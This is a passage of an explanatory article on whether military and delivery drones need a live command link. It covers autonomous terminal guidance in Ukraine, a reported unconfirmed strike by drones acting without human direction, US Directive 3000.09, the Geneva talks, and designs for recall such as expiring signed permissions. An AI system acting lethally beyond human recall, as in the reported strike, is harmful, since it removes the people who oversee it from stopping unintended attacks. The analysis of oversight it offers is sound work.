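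Zhluktenko also said that fibre was less common at the front than it used to be, which seems to conflict with the National Guard's 70% figure. In January, an officer had told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones were at most 15% of all drones along the front. Units differ in what they can afford and how much jamming they face, so the 70% probably reflects one force's choice, not the Ukrainian average.

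A fibre-optic cable wouldn't suit the medicine drone. The spool alone would use up the payload of an aircraft like Wing's, and every delivery would leave a strand of fibre across the neighbourhood.

### Attacks that finish without a link

Many military drones now need a pilot for most of the flight but not at the end. The pilot marks a target in the video, and software tracks it even if the radio fails. The systems Smith examined in March 2026 in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* still needed a person to choose the target, but they could navigate, continue under jamming and complete the strike on their own. A soldier quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»* said the AI could spot a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot saw it.

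Drones that choose their own targets are a larger step. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one, a Russian model called the V2U, in October 2025. A captured drone can show what its software was able to do, but not how often Russia lets such drones choose targets.

The best-known claim about a flight with no link to an operator comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He told New Scientist in June 2026 that, two years earlier, drones in what he called "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers without human direction. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the ten aircraft received their instructions before launch and sent back no video. People had to fly other drones in afterwards to learn that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers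 and a truck.

Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence for these deaths, and he sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed, and AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* says his company has not repeated the test. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage, but the same article says the country has no official policy on such weapons.

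In October 2026, in a case closer to the delivery firm's business, a National Guard unit sent an AI-driven ground robot on a supply run near Kharkiv. The robot drove 19 kilometres by itself, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). A robot can drive itself and still have a working link, so the distance alone doesn't show that its operators gave up the ability to stop it.

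The public record supports software that finishes an attack on a target a person has chosen, but it gives much weaker support to the routine use of drones that nobody can reach. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years.

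### The case for doing without the link

If jamming stops most radio-controlled drones, an army that insists on a radio link may have no working drones to exercise authority over. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI is "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival", as NDTV reported. Maksym Savanevskyi explains in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) why jamming may be becoming less effective against drones that guide themselves.

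In the older case of artillery, a gunner exercises authority over a shell by choosing where and when to fire it, even though the shell can't be recalled. On this view, an operator who picks the target and launches the drone has exercised the same kind of authority, and a radio link adds only a way for the enemy to interfere.

A command link may also preserve less human judgment than it seems to. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. If he is right, a drone whose operator defers to it is under little more human control than a drone with no link, and the link gives attackers a possible way in.

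### The case for keeping it

The shell comparison works only for short flights towards a fixed point. A shell lands within a minute or two, roughly where the gunner aimed it. A drone that searches an area for an hour may pick a target that wasn't there at launch, and by then the area may contain people who have surrendered or an ambulance collecting the wounded.

Authority over a machine includes being able to change an order, which the laws of war sometimes require. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A commander who learns this while out of contact with the drone can't call off the attack.

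McAuliffe, a weapons-technology expert at the University of Notre Dame, fears that the pressure to deploy autonomous drones will "completely push aside" human decisions about proportionate force and sparing civilians. She is more concerned with targeting than with recall. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) addressed recall directly in its 2021 position, which asked for human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds told UNITED24 Media in August 2026 that the rules need more clarity.

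How much a missing link matters depends largely on how long it is missing. Suppose events that would make the operator call the drone back happen on average once every ten hours of flight. The chance of at least one such event in *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10). At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, so the chance is about 0.1%. For a two-hour search, it is about 18%. The rate is invented, but the ratio between the two cases would be similar for any low rate.

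An operator who chose the target and then loses contact for 36 seconds has kept most of their authority. An operator who sends out a drone to search for two hours, with no video and no way to stop it, has decided little beyond the launch. That operator doesn't control the drone, even though no outsider has taken it over.

### What the US directive asks for

The US Defense Department issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. It allows such weapons, but senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before use.

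The directive requires designers to make weapons robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks or to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". It defines failures to include those caused by jamming, spoofing and enemy cyber attacks, so designers must account for hijacking too. The 2023 edition also calls for protection against tampering and for cybersecurity suited to the harm that interference could cause.

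Removing the link helps with one of these duties by closing a route for unauthorised parties, but it may hurt the other by taking away the operator's chance to halt an unintended attack. The directive doesn't rank the two duties. It requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't do that, it must break off or request further input from the operator. A drone without a link can't request input, so it would have to break off.

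The 2012 edition was more specific about lost links. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle was allowed to select only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. This rule permits the 36-second final approach but not the two-hour search, at least for weapons in that category.

### The talks in Geneva

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

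Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement, but Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks ended without a mandate for a treaty. Some observers now want a process outside the convention, which could move faster but might not include the countries that make most of the weapons.

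The drafters can build on work from 2023, when an expert group under the same convention agreed that states should, when necessary, limit how long, how widely and on what scale such weapons operate. These limits don't require a command link, and they would work on a delivery drone as well as on a weapon.

### Limits, expiry and recall

The simplest design fixes a time and an area before launch. The medicine drone might get 15 minutes and a narrow corridor to Mill Lane, after which it must land at a prepared site. Jamming doesn't affect these limits, because the drone needs no further messages to follow them. The time limit is harder to defeat than the area limit, since a false satellite position shifts the corridor but need not affect an onboard clock. The time limit also caps the distance, because a drone flying at 104 kilometres an hour in still air can't get more than 26 kilometres away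 in 15 minutes, whatever its navigation system reports.

Limits don't improve what the drone does inside them. Kokhanovskyy's drones reportedly had a defined area too, and attacked whatever they found there.

A stricter design gives the drone a permission that expires unless the operator renews it, much like the radio stop button that works by ending a stream of signed messages. For example, each signed permission might last three minutes, with the ground station sending a new one every 30 seconds. The employee recalls the drone by no longer sending them, which a jammer can't prevent. Each permission carries its own expiry time, so an attacker can't extend it by replaying an old one.

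A jammer can also end the flight, but only by blocking the link for at least two and a half minutes, since the drone may have received its last permission up to 30 seconds before the jamming began. The employee may have to wait the full three minutes for the drone to end its flight, and it can fly 5.2 kilometres in that time. Making the permission a minute longer adds a minute to both the jamming needed and the employee's longest wait, so the firm has to choose whether resistance to jamming or fast recall matters more on a given route.

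The last design lets the drone fly its mission alone but adds a slow, authenticated radio link that carries a single order, "come back". As with the clerk's stop-only key, someone who stole the link's key could only end flights. Sending the order slowly makes it harder to jam. A signed 54-byte (432-bit) command takes about 0.02 seconds at 19,200 bits per second and 4.3 seconds at 100, so at the slower rate the same transmitter puts 192 times as much energy into each bit. If the signal stays spread over the same band, a jammer needs about 192 times the power or has to be about 14 times closer. Hills and buildings would change these figures in practice. If the jammer still blocks the order, the drone completes its mission.

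| Design | When a jammer blocks the radio | How the operator can still stop the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | No effect | Immediately, unless the cable breaks |
| No link | No effect | Not at all |
| Time and area limits | The drone carries on within its limits | Only by waiting for the time to run out |
| Expiring permission | The drone carries on for up to three minutes, then uses its fallback | By waiting up to three minutes |
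| Recall link | The drone finishes its mission | Not until the order gets through |
| Expiring permission with a recall link | The drone carries on for up to three minutes, then uses its fallback | By waiting up to three minutes |

For deliveries, the combination in the last row plus a time limit seems best. While the radio works, the employee can recall the drone in seconds, and a jammer can delay the recall by only a few minutes. The drawback is an occasional lost delivery.

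An army would find that drawback harder to accept. If a drone breaks off its attack when its permission expires, an enemy can protect a target by jamming the area around it for long enough. Ukraine and Russia therefore have good reason to avoid expiry where they need it most. But they still seem to care about staying in contact with their drones. According to Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026), Russia has extended its control of some drones to 175 kilometres by having radios relay one another's signals. It would have little reason to do this if it were satisfied with drones it couldn't reach.
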